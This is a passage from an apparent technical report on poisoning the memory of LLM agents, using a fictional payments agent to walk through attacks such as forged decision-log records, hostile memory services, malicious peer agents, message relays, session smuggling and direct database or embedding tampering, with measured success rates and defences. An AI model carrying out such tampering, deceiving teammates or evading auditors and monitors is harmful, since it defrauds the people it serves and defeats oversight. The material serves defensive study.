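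This check has a serious gap for the lookup tool, because the criminals can leave the description exactly as the company approved it and return a different account number. The hash covers only the tool's description, but the payments company also depends on account numbers, which are supposed to change whenever a supplier switches banks.

No framework that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares tool descriptions over time. They sent five reports about this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain wrote of its own library, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." Microsoft replied that an attack on its AutoGen framework requires the attacker to already control the server, and that AutoGen's documentation tells developers to treat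 servers as trusted.

Each of these answers is defensible alone, since a library that silently altered descriptions would cause its own problems and a company should vet its suppliers. But vetting happens before the hostile update, and Huang and colleagues' findings about approval dialogs give little reason to rely on people reviewing calls afterwards. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps existing defences onto the parts of an MCP system and finds persistent gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain. Existing benchmarks also create little pressure to close these gaps. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that two of three existing benchmarks do not cover changes made after approval.

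Until that changes, the payments company should assume that the comparison is its own job.

### Permission to write entries

If the lookup tool has its own credential for the memory interface, the criminals no longer need to persuade the agent to save anything.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, published in July 2026, tests an attack called FARMA (Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack). The attacker can add entries to the agent's memory and knows its format from public documentation, but can't read existing entries or change the agent's model or prompt. The researchers consider a compromised tool with write permission one way to gain this access.

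The attacker first forges three records in the style of the agent's own decision log, stating that a safety check has already taken place. The agent can reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to repeat the check. None of the records contains an order to skip it, so a keyword filter has nothing to catch. The attacker labels each record as written by the agent and verified, and the memory accepts these labels without checking them. The attacker then adds ten more records that cite the earlier ones as precedent. This raises the odds that a search will retrieve a forged record and makes the false history look well established.

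The researchers tried this on three types of agent: one that imports health records and is supposed to validate patient data first, one that answers questions and is supposed to look facts up, and one that shops online and is supposed to compare products before buying. In each of 50 trials, they ran the same task twice, first with an empty memory and then with the forged records in place. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second, which excluded cases where the agent would have skipped the check anyway.

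| Agent | Models | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), and the health-record results were identical for all three models. The other figures are rough because there were so few trials. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the question-answering agent without a defence runs from 38.5 to 65.2 per cent. All three models are now old. The clean runs also used an empty memory, so they give little idea of how much effect 13 forged records would have among the payments agent's 40,000.

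The researchers attribute the difference between the agents to the evidence available to each one when it made its decision. The health-record agent had to choose between importing the data directly and validating or rejecting it. The forged records named the exact source, and nothing else in the prompt contradicted them. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages and the shopping agent had three product listings, so each had something to weigh against the false history. This explanation is plausible, but the agents also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the amount of evidence given to a single agent.

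If the explanation is right, the payments agent is vulnerable, because deciding whether to pay an invoice looks much more like the health-record task. The criminals could write an entry giving their own account as the supplier's, with a note that staff had confirmed it by phone, and then add several entries recording trouble-free payments to that account. The company could give the agent competing evidence by showing it the account on the last invoice a person approved, taken from the accounting system instead of from memory. A mismatch would be a good reason to stop and ask, though it wouldn't prove fraud, since suppliers do change banks.

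A-MemGuard, an existing defence, compares new entries with the agent's history and filters out those that don't fit. FARMA defeats it by supplying enough consistent forgeries that they become the history it compares against. A more expensive version, which uses a language model as the judge, also failed in every trial on the health-record agent. Its small improvements on the other two agents were well within the margin of error.

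The researchers' own defence, SENTINEL, screens entries before storage. Four simple layers check keywords, declared sources and suspicious patterns. A fifth, the Reasoning Guard, looks for signs of forgery in an entry's structure, such as citing more earlier runs than the store contains. Only the guard was effective against FARMA. On the health-record agent, it stopped every attack by itself, while the other four layers together stopped none.

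SENTINEL's source check failed because it relied on a label that the attacker filled in. The check trusts entries labelled as the agent's own more than those labelled as coming from a tool. If the memory interface had set the source itself, based on the credential used for the write, the forged entries would have been marked as coming from a tool. Logging credentials would also help detect the tampering afterwards, because an entry labelled as the agent's own but written with the lookup tool's credential is unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

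SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine entries, 300 captured from working agents and 26 written by hand. At the payments agent's 2,000 entries a day, though, even a false-alarm rate too low to show up in that sample could matter. Part of SENTINEL is derived from FARMA's own templates, and in a preliminary test it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its rules.

### Permission that nobody meant to grant

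A tool can change an agent's memory without a credential for the memory interface if it runs on the same machine, under an account that can edit the memory files. MemoryTrap, the Claude Code flaw, allowed this. In Cisco's account of its work, the user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude Code notices that some packages are missing and offers to install them, and the user agrees. Package installers can run scripts for legitimate reasons, but a malicious package can use this ability to run code with all of the user's permissions.

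In Cisco's demonstration, the script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that attacker-chosen text entered the agent's context before every prompt. Turning off automatic memory would not have helped, because the script set it to turn back on at each launch. The changes persisted across sessions and reboots.

The poisoned files carried unusual authority because the version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which holds a model's basic instructions. The researchers first planted a harmless rule to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it every time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep a secret key. The agent recommended putting it in a source file that the whole team would share, and gave no warning. Cisco doesn't report a success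 rate, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem it found, and one of the researchers, writing for OWASP, calls it the right fix for that path. The fix lowers the authority of a poisoned memory file but doesn't stop a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it regards the machine's user as fully trusted, that scripts running as the user are allowed by design to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

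This is a common position in computer security, since a malicious program running as the user can do plenty of harm without touching an agent's memory. It does mean a log of file changes might be of little use, because it would show the user's own account editing the user's own files shortly after the user approved an installation.

For the payments agent, the equivalent would be a lookup tool that the company runs on its own server, under an account that can also open the memory database. An update to the tool could then replace the supplier's verified account number directly. The developers may not have meant to give the tool this access, and a list of memory credentials wouldn't show it. To find it, they would have to check which accounts can write to the database file and what else runs under those accounts.

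### When the tool is the memory service

Many developers connect their agent to an outside memory service instead of building their own. The service stores entries and searches them on request. If attackers take over the service, they can add, change or delete any entry.

Attackers who control a memory service may not need to alter anything in storage. When a company's payments agent asks for a supplier's account number, the service can return the attackers' number and leave the genuine entry untouched. An auditor who later opened the entry would find the right number. The only reliable evidence would be a record, kept by the company's own software, of what the service returned to the agent.

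An attacker who controls the memory service can also influence which tools the agent uses. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where an agent has a safe tool and a risky one, such as one that inspects a server's logs and one that shuts the server down. Both tools are legitimate, and the attacker leaves them unchanged but adds three records to a memory of 300 genuine ones. The added records resemble a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy. All three make the risky tool look like the sensible choice without ordering the agent to use it.

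In tests on ten models that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, the attack worked between 50.5 and 85.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. The rate was highest for Claude Opus 4.1, which was far from the weakest model tested. The researchers wrote the records directly into the store to represent a compromised memory service. When they delivered the same records through ordinary conversation, so that the memory software rewrote them first, the attack success rate fell by an average of only 9.9 per cent.

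In one test, replacing varied records with three of the same type lowered the ASR from 78.6 to 59.4 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a statistic, an incident and a policy look like three independent sources that agree. FARMA exploits a similar weakness by having its forgeries cite one another. In both cases, agreement between entries is poor evidence that they are true, because one attacker could have written all of them.

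The best of the three filters that Zhang and colleagues tried, a separate language model that looked for suspicious entries, still left the attack success rate (ASR) at 54.9 per cent. A larger memory helped somewhat more. The ASR fell to 43.1 per cent when the store grew to 2,000 genuine records and the attacker took no further action.

The payments agent's 40,000 entries do not necessarily protect it. A search about one supplier returns entries about that supplier, and the false ones may have only a handful of others to compete with. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) also found that a single malicious record among 100 harmless ones still controlled an agent's choice of tool in at least 91.7 per cent of trials. That record was blunter, designed to override the agent's usual preference. Labelling the risky tool as harmful did not reliably stop the agent from choosing it.

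Suppose the payments agent can check an account number with either the supplier's bank or the lookup tool, and the criminals control both the lookup firm and the memory service. They could write in a few memory entries that the bank's service is often out of date and the lookup tool has proved more accurate. When the next invoice arrives, the agent uses the lookup tool, receives the criminals' account number and pays into that account. An investigator who searched the agent's memory for the number would not find it.

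## What a malicious peer agent can change

The payments company can restrict its lookup tool to a few fixed fields, such as a supplier's name and account number. It can't restrict the procurement agent as tightly, because a hand-off summary is supposed to explain what the company ordered and what the payments agent should know about the order. Suppose criminals control the procurement agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a supplier's catalogue. What they can change depends on whether the agent only takes part in the work, can write to a shared memory, or relays other agents' messages.

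### Participant, writer or relay

As an ordinary participant, the procurement agent can put false statements into its own hand-offs but can't alter what anyone else wrote. The software saves the hand-offs whole, so this is write level 2. A log that keeps each message with its sender would correctly show the procurement agent as the source of a false statement. But the source can become less clear if the software later presents the whole exchange as a record of something the team did successfully.

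If the two agents share a memory, the procurement agent can write entries there at level 3 without sending the payments agent anything. As with a tool that has write permission, an investigator may see only the source that the writer declared, and the procurement agent could declare the payments agent as the source.

A malicious agent that relays messages between other agents, such as a coordinator that handles all of a company's agent traffic, can rewrite, drop, delay or reorder them. Even if it can't access stored entries, the receiver will save an altered message under the original sender's name, so the evidence points to an innocent agent. If the relay drops a message, it leaves no false text, and the receiver's log will look as if the sender never sent it.

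Attribution can also fail because software treats an agent as a trusted person. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes a flaw, since fixed, in one of Google's code repositories. An agent open to the public commented from an account with collaborator rights, so an outsider could use it to command a more privileged agent.

### A false claim inside successful work

A malicious peer agent may have its best opportunity to tamper with memory when a job goes well. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this in November 2026 with an attack called MIMPA (Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack).

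In the experiment, three agents answer a multiple-choice question over two rounds. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other two answers and revises its own, and the majority answer becomes the team's answer. If it is correct, the software saves the whole exchange in shared memory. Before each new question, the software retrieves the three saved exchanges most similar to that question and shows them to all the agents as past successes.

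One of the three agents is malicious. It has a question that the team will face later (the target) and a wrong answer to promote, but it doesn't have the right answer and can't write to memory directly. Ten other questions come before the target, and the agent picks the three most similar to the target. It answers those three correctly and adds a note to each response. The note describes the target question, gives a false "correction" that supports the wrong answer, and says that the correction applies only to that case. This limit keeps the note from interfering with the current question, so the team usually gets that question right and the software saves the note with everything else. When the target arrives, the software retrieves the note and the malicious agent urges the others to apply it.

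Ahn and Chang ran this on 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (reasoning-heavy questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions). All the agents used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets on which the team switched to the attacker's chosen answer, counting only targets it answered correctly without an attack.

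| Condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in memory, attacker present for the target | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Note in memory, attacker absent for the target | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Same claim made directly, no note in memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, the full attack changed 27 of 83 answers, while the direct claim changed three. The middle row matters for incident response because it shows that much of the danger remains after the malicious agent is removed from the team.

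The honest agents often had the right answer but followed the stored note anyway. One agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78, then followed the retrieved note's instruction to choose $4,738.42. Ahn and Chang conclude that the note seems credible because of the team's earlier success. This is probably part of the explanation, but the honest agents also saw the stored note before they had answered, and saw the direct claim only after committing to an answer. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

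The attack was stronger on Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from Google, with success rates of 87.8, 92.6 and 89.9 per cent. The direct claim's success rate never exceeded 7.6 per cent on that model. Gemma was therefore better than the smaller model at rejecting a teammate's false claim, but worse at rejecting the same claim from memory. With only two models tested, this may not be a general pattern, but it does mean that a company can't assume that agents which resist false claims in live discussion will also resist them in stored records.

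### Where a defender can interrupt the attack

For the attack to work, the software has to store the note, a later search has to retrieve it, and the team has to follow it. Ahn and Chang measured each stage as a share of the cases that got through the stage before, so the three rates multiply to give the ASR. For MMLU-Pro with the basic memory:

0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325

They also tested G-Memory, an existing system that organises past work into a hierarchy and gives agents one past exchange plus three general lessons. Each cell below gives the rate with the basic memory, then the rate with G-Memory.

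| Benchmark | Stored | Retrieved | Influential | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 98.8% / 95.1% | 86.6% / 55.8% | 38.0% / 41.9% | 32.5% / 22.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 100.0% / 98.7% | 96.4% / 51.3% | 82.5% / 67.5% | 79.5% / 34.2% |
| MedMCQA | 98.5% / 94.7% | 100.0% / 58.3% | 80.3% / 71.4% | 79.1% / 39.5% |

Halving any one rate halves the ASR, so a defender can work on whichever stage is easiest to improve. Storage has the most room for improvement because almost nothing blocked the attack there. The basic memory checked only whether the team's answer was right, which the attacker had ensured.

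However, a filter on storage has to be very good, because the attacker plants three notes and needs only one to get through. If the filter catches each note half the time, independently, at least one gets through in 87.5 per cent of cases (1 − 0.5³). The filter would have to catch about four notes in five to bring that below half. But if the company reviews everything the agent has written after a single catch, even a filter that catches half the notes would trigger a review in 87.5 per cent of cases.

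Retrieval was easy for the attacker partly because the memory held only ten earlier questions and three records were retrieved each time. Planting notes at random would have put at least one among the three closest matches 70.8 per cent of the time, and choosing similar questions raised this to 96 per cent. G-Memory's lower retrieval rates may be due as much to showing one past exchange instead of three as to its more careful organisation. On TruthfulQA, G-Memory also removed most of the attacker's benefit from using memory, since the full attack succeeded 34.2 per cent of the time and the direct claim 25.3 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

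The influence rate was lowest on MMLU-Pro, where agents could work out the answer themselves and sometimes trusted their own reasoning over the note. They were less able to do this for questions about medical facts or popular misconceptions.

Ahn and Chang also had a separate model, gpt-5.4-mini, audit the transcripts for signs that an agent was undermining the team. It read the three exchanges with planted notes and the target exchange. Counting an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged none of the four lowered the attack success rate with basic memory from 32.5 to 15.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5 to 45.8 on TruthfulQA and from 79.1 to 67.2 on MedMCQA. With G-Memory, the audited rates were 7.4, 17.7 and 27.6 per cent.

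These figures overstate how well the auditor would prevent attacks, because many of its flags came from the target exchange, after the team had already answered. With basic memory, it flagged at least one planted note in 27.7 per cent of MMLU-Pro cases, 33.7 per cent of TruthfulQA cases and only 3.0 per cent of MedMCQA cases. A false medical statement looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the medicine. The auditor read only transcripts from attacks, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

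### The same attack on the payments agent

In January, the procurement agent orders printer paper and hands the order over for payment. The price, quantity and supplier's account number are correct, so the payment goes through and the paper arrives. The hand-off also contains a note that this supplier's maintenance invoices should be paid into a different account. There is no maintenance invoice yet, so nobody acts on the note, and the software saves the hand-off and marks it as completed.

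In June, the supplier sends its first maintenance invoice. The payments agent searches its memory for the supplier, finds the January hand-off and pays the criminals. Someone who examined every message the procurement agent sent in June would find nothing wrong.

Ahn and Chang assume that a MIMPA attacker knows the future task, and acknowledge that this may not hold in a changing environment. The assumption is reasonable here because the procurement agent places the orders and so knows which invoices will arrive. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and agents without tools, so the percentages don't transfer to payments. But the payments agent can't work out an account number by reasoning, which makes it more like a medical fact than the answer to a sum.

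The company could interrupt this attack at each of the three stages. When it stores a completed hand-off, it could mark as confirmed only the details that the payment tested, here the price of the paper and the account that received the money. When the payments agent needs an account number, it could search only the verified-account entries and not the hand-offs. Before paying, the agent could compare the number with the last invoice a person approved. If all three measures fail, the saved hand-off still lists the procurement agent as its author, so an investigator who finds the January note will know to examine that agent next.

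### Spreading through shared memory

In the January example, the procurement agent sent the payments agent a message. Shared memory can also carry a false entry between agents that never communicate, as *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes. One agent writes a false note in its private memory. The software later promotes the note to shared memory, perhaps because the task it came from went well. Another agent searches shared memory for help with a related task, retrieves the note and relies on it.

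A monitor that reads messages between agents would miss this, because no message carried the note. The spread can also hide where the note came from. If the company's expenses agent reads the procurement agent's false note and writes its own summary, the payments agent may find the summary under the expenses agent's name.

MAPLE-Guard checks a memory entry when an agent writes it, when a search retrieves it, when the software promotes it to shared memory, and when another agent is about to reuse it. Fixed rules score each entry on eight signals. Where the entry came from and how it has spread make up 44 per cent of the score, so an entry with harmless wording can still be scored as risky. After each task, MAPLE-Guard raises or lowers the trust it assigns to the entries the agents used, depending on whether the task succeeded.

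Xiong and colleagues tested MAPLE-Guard in August 2026 on teams of eight agents, three of them malicious. Their main measure of harm is the share of honest agents' final answers that both drew on a poisoned entry and failed the task. This measure doesn't show that the poison caused the failure or that the attacker got the intended result. On MMLU, a set of academic questions, MAPLE-Guard reduced the share from 51.4 to 0.3 per cent with Qwen3.5-122B and from 75.1 to 5.8 per cent with Gemma 4 31B.

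Defences that monitor communication were less consistent. Six of them reduced the Qwen figure to between 5.6 and 11.0 per cent, but the Gemma figure was between 74.2 and 87.7 per cent, about the same as without a defence or worse.

The most valuable of the four checks was the one on promotion. In a test with long user histories, removing it raised the harm measure from 0.9 to 14.5 per cent and cut task success from 73.6 to 60.0 per cent, while removing any other check did less damage. This makes sense, because promotion makes one agent's false belief available to all of them. In a separate test on choosing actions in apps, the harm measure was 21.6 per cent when entries were checked only at retrieval, compared with 0.1 per cent with all four checks.

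MAPLE-Guard did much less for bigger teams, reducing the harm measure from 26.5 to 23.2 per cent with 30 agents and from 24.3 to 21.8 per cent with 50. In a test of attacks through tools, it left the Gemma figure at 56.1 per cent, while PIGuard, a simpler filter that screens retrieved text, brought it down to 32.3 per cent. The tests were also limited to attackers who didn't know about the guard, and the guard relies on accurate records of who wrote each entry.

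MAPLE-Guard also used the benchmark's answer key to check whether each task had succeeded. Without that feedback, the harm measure in the app test rose from 0.1 to 16.3 per cent. The payments company has no answer key and might not learn that a payment went astray until the supplier complained weeks later. The trust updates could also help an insider like the one in MIMPA, because MAPLE-Guard credits every entry that agents used in a successful task, whether or not it contributed. A poisoned hand-off could therefore gain trust until the invoice it targets arrives.

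Companies can also have agents exchange entries one at a time instead of sharing a memory store. In *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the receiving agent checks each entry again before saving it in a separate local memory. Agents also keep a signed record of their exchanges, so if an agent signs two conflicting records for the same place in the sequence, those records prove its misconduct. This would expose a procurement agent that gave two other agents different versions of its history, but not one that gave every agent the same false account number.

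### Rewriting messages between other agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, February 2025) studies an attacker in the relay position, who can read and change the messages going to one victim agent but can't touch anything else and doesn't know how the team is organised. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, judges how well its previous attempt worked, and writes new instructions for the victim. The victim's reply then carries the attacker's influence to the rest of the team.

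All the agents in the main tests used GPT-4o, now an older model. The attack succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time in every arrangement tested, and more than 70 per cent in most. Rates were generally highest when the agents worked in a chain, each passing its result to the next. In one set of biology questions, the attacker changed the final answer as intended 93.1 per cent of the time in a chain, but 43.9 per cent when all three agents could talk to one another. The researchers suggest that open discussion gives honest agents a chance to object.

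The victim's position mattered as much. In the same open discussion, intercepting messages to the last speaker instead of the second raised the rate from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent. The payments agent is badly placed by this measure, because it comes last in a chain and no other agent reviews its decision before the money leaves.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which teams of agents write software. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attacker's unwanted code was added in at least 75.7 per cent of trials, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never succeeded when the victim was the chief executive or chief product officer agent, but it succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3 per cent of trials against the two agents involved in coding. The researchers credit ChatDev's rules, which limit what a message can achieve by specifying the goal and output of each phase.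 A hand-off form with fixed fields might similarly leave no room for a note about maintenance invoices, but a relay could still change the account number if the form has a field for it.

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, which followed in August 2025, criticises this kind of interception for relying on obvious persuasion and instead trains an attacking model to plan subtle changes over many rounds. It also notes that channels between agents often lack rigorous authentication and integrity checks. If the original sender signed each message, the receiver could at least detect rewriting.

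A malicious peer can drop, delay or reorder genuine messages without adding false text, so a content filter can't detect the tampering. Suppose a supplier changes banks, and the procurement agent sends the new account number through a relay that criminals control. If they drop the message, the payments agent keeps paying an account that the supplier may have closed. If the procurement agent sends a warning about a fraudulent invoice, they can hold it until after the payment. If it sends a wrong account number and then a correction, they can swap the two so that the payments agent saves the wrong number as the latest. The simplest defence is for the sender to number its messages and for the receiver to stop and ask about gaps.

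An attacker can get a similar effect without sitting between two other agents. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent misuses a conversation that the victim agent started. The victim sends an ordinary request, and before answering it, the malicious agent adds turns containing questions or instructions, which the victim handles as part of the task. The demonstrations used Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents. The researchers stress that the weakness lies in how readily agents trust one another and could affect any protocol that retains earlier turns.

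In one Unit 42 demonstration, a research assistant asked a financial assistant harmless-looking follow-up questions and obtained its chat history, instructions and list of tools. In another, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. Unit 42 gave no success rates and said at the time that it had not seen the attack in real use.

The user would normally see only the final answer, but the financial assistant's log recorded everything, including 17 extra rows between the request and the answer in the first demonstration. A company could look for sessions where a simple request led to an unusually long exchange. Unlike a relay's changes, the smuggled turns appear under the right name, because the malicious agent sent them. For the same reason, signing messages wouldn't stop the attack. Unit 42 recommends that a person confirm sensitive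 actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence.

### What a receiver can verify about an untrusted sender

Authentication is little help when the sender is lying, so *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes proof-carrying messages, which let a receiver check some of the sender's claims without trusting the sender.

In PCM, an agent's tool calls go through a separate service called the signer, which holds the keys and keeps a log that the agent can't write to. When the agent reports an event to another agent, it attaches the relevant log records, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver checks the records and gives each claim one of three results. A claim is proven if a party other than the sender recorded the event. It is unproven if only the sender's word supports it or if the evidence shows less than the sender claims. It fails if the evidence is invalid or contradicts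 the claim.

The current version covers four kinds of claim: that a particular test command ran successfully, that a named person approved a particular call, that the agent connected to a particular server, and that it wrote a file with particular contents.

A log record of an approval isn't enough on its own, because agents choose the names of their own calls. A dishonest agent could ask a manager to approve a harmless file read under a name that suggests a refund. PCM therefore links the approval to the request that the manager answered and to the call behind that request, which shows what the manager approved. The sender can also ask the receiver to check that the approval covers the current request, so that an agent can't use approval for a $5 refund to justify a $50 one.

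Ghosh tested PCM in October 2026 on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. Plain A2A accepted all 712 because it cannot check such claims. A receiver that also acted on unproven messages would have acted on 86 lies, or 12 per cent, so keeping the number to ten depends on the receiver not acting on unproven messages. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, and PCM might accept more lies if someone else wrote them.

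The ten accepted lies all used stale evidence. In each, a test had passed, the code had changed and the test had then failed, but the sender cited only the earlier pass. PCM proves that something happened but not that it is still true, and the sender chooses which records to show. PCM also doesn't reveal a sender's intentions. It relies entirely on the signer, so anyone who stole the signer's key could forge messages, approvals and evidence.

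None of the four claim types can prove that a bank account belongs to a supplier. The procurement agent could prove that it connected to the bank's server, but not what the bank replied. The most useful proof would be that a named member of staff had approved this account for this supplier. The company could require that proof before the payments agent saves any new account number, although someone the criminals had already fooled could still give a genuine approval.

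The January hand-off would get past PCM unless the company added such a rule. A PCM message can carry free text alongside its formal claims, and the receiver's verdict doesn't cover whether that text is true. The procurement agent could prove that a manager approved the paper order, put the note about maintenance invoices in the free text, and receive a verdict of "accept" for the whole message. If the payments agent then saved the message with that verdict as its trust level, the false account number would look verified in June. The software should save the result for each claim separately and label the free text as unproven.

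## What direct access to storage can change

At write level 4, an attacker can alter the payments agent's memory directly in its database, without sending the agent a message or answering one of its tool calls, and the agent gets no sign of the change.

### Who has this access

An outsider may find a database exposed to the internet, or steal the password to one that isn't. Database administrators and the people who run the company's cloud account have access as part of their jobs. If an agent keeps its memory in ordinary files, any malicious program running under the same user account can edit them, as the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code did. Someone whose only permission is to restore backups can replace the whole store without being able to read or edit individual entries.

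Attackers with direct access to storage don't all have the same powers. *SMSR* (2026), a proposed defence, considers attackers who get in through a misconfigured database, a flaw that lets them add commands to its queries, or a stolen backup. It assumes that they can add entries but can't edit or delete any. Some databases do restrict writers this way, but a defence designed around that assumption may not protect against deletions.

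*MAFIA* (2026) argues that attacks on storage are rarely practical, because outside users of a deployed agent don't have database privileges. This is true of a correctly configured system, but it doesn't cover insiders. Two flaws that researchers found in 2026 also gave outsiders far more access than the owners intended.

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook's database provider, Supabase, expects such keys to be public, provided that the owner sets rules on which rows each visitor can reach. Moltbook had set none, so anyone could read and write every table without logging in. One table held 1.5 million access tokens, and anyone who copied a token could post as the agent it belonged to.

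Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Moltbook closed the tables containing tokens and owners' details at 23:29, then private messages and votes at 00:13. At 00:31 the researchers discovered that they could still change posts, and proved it by replacing the title and text of a live one. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00. For 75 minutes after the first fix, outsiders could still rewrite what the agents were reading. Wiz argues that write access is a greater risk than leaked tokens and email addresses, because an attacker can use it to plant instructions that spread from agent to agent.

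Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, notes that many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, which has access to users' files, passwords and online services. But a post becomes agent memory only when an agent saves it, and Wiz reports no malicious edits. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of people leaving such databases open than of altered memories causing harm.

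The second flaw directly affected agent memory in Ruflo, open-source software for running groups of coding agents. Its default setup left a control interface open to the network without authentication, according to *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An attacker could use the interface to run commands, read the owner's API keys and poison the store of patterns that the agents had learned. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours of the disclosure on 30 June, but that the effects of tampering could persist. Installing the fix stops new intrusions but does not remove any false entries already in the store.

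### Nine ways to change a store

Suppose that on Monday the criminals fool the company's staff with a forged letter, and the payments agent saves the criminals' bank account as a supplier's verified account. On Tuesday the supplier phones to object, and the agent saves a correction. By Thursday the criminals have the database password, and an invoice from the supplier is due on Friday.

| Operation | What the criminals do | What the agent can then find |
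|---|---|---|
| Insert | Add an entry dated Wednesday that gives their account again | A false entry alongside the true one |
| Edit | Change the account number in Tuesday's correction | A false entry instead of the true one |
| Delete | Remove the correction | Monday's entry, with nothing to contradict it |
| Cut off the newest entries | Remove everything saved since Tuesday morning | A complete record up to Monday night |
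| Reorder | Swap the two entries, so that Monday's looks like the latest | Both entries, word for word |
| Change labels | Mark the correction as unverified | Both entries, word for word |
| Change an embedding | Alter the correction's embedding so that searches don't return it | Monday's entry, although the correction is still in the database |
| Roll back | Restore Monday night's backup | The store exactly as it was on Monday night |
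| Show different versions | Remove the correction from the copy the agent searches, but not from the copy auditors read | Monday's entry, while auditors find both |

Only inserting and editing add new text to the store. In the other seven cases, the agent itself wrote every remaining account number, including the criminals' number, which it saved on Monday. A filter that looks for suspicious text can't catch these changes, because a deleted entry leaves no text to check and the surviving entries are genuine.

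*MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, treats the deletion of memory files and database records as separate kinds of attack, because agents depend on that material for later tasks. Deletion works particularly well against corrections and warnings. If the agent has stored a note that a supplier is under investigation, deleting the note removes the agent's only reason to stop. Without another record of the note, the agent can't tell that it is missing from search results. An investigator who notices the gap may not be able to tell whether an attacker caused it, because memory software also deletes entries for ordinary reasons, such as merging duplicates or meeting a privacy request.

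Deleting an entry from the middle of the store may leave a gap in the numbering, but cutting off the newest entries leaves none, and the result looks like a store that hasn't received any more entries yet. This agent saves 2,000 entries a day, so if the criminals remove everything since Tuesday morning, it will lose its notes on several days of payments, and the staff will probably notice. The criminals would do better to act within minutes of the correction, when the cut would remove only a few other entries.

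Reordering entries matters if the software treats the last entry about a supplier as the current one. Changing a label is easy to miss if the company's checks cover only an entry's text. If the correction were no longer labelled as verified, it would still contain the right account number, but an agent that pays only into verified accounts would ignore it and use Monday's entry.

An attacker may not need special equipment to show the agent and its auditors different versions of a memory. Large databases often keep extra copies, called replicas, so that one machine doesn't have to answer every query. If the agent searches a replica and the auditors use the main database, an administrator can alter only the replica. A compromised memory service can also give each reader a different answer.

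### Hiding an entry by changing its embedding

An agent that searches by meaning can find an entry only through its embedding, but a company may protect the text without protecting the embedding. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) compared major vector databases and found that they don't appear to check by default where a stored embedding came from, or to keep a tamper-evident record of later changes.

The obvious check is to recompute the embedding from the protected text and compare it with the stored one, but *Signed but Steerable* (November 2026) shows how this can fail. Vector databases can save space through product quantisation, which cuts each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match from a fixed list. The stored embedding is then inexact even if nobody has touched it, so the check has to tolerate the largest error that quantisation alone causes. For one index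 of 57,638 documents, this was an angle of 37.97 degrees.

That allows an attacker to make large changes. Suppose Tuesday's correction lies 25 degrees from the agent's query, so its similarity score is cos 25° = 0.91. An attacker could turn its embedding another 37 degrees away from the query, lowering the score to cos 62° = 0.47, and still pass the check. Many other entries about suppliers might then rank above the correction.

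The researchers ran their attack in the opposite direction, to promote a document. For each of 60 queries, they chose an irrelevant document that ranked between 11th and 60th. They replaced pieces of its compressed embedding to raise its score, using only changes that would pass the check. The chosen document ranked first for at least a quarter of the queries. They present the result as proof that the attack is possible, so the rate might be quite different for another database or a more skilled attacker.

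The payments company can largely avoid this problem by not compressing its embeddings. Its 40,000 entries would take up only about 246 megabytes, assuming 1,536 numbers per embedding, a common length, and four bytes per number. A recomputed embedding should then match the stored one almost exactly, if the company still uses the same embedding model.

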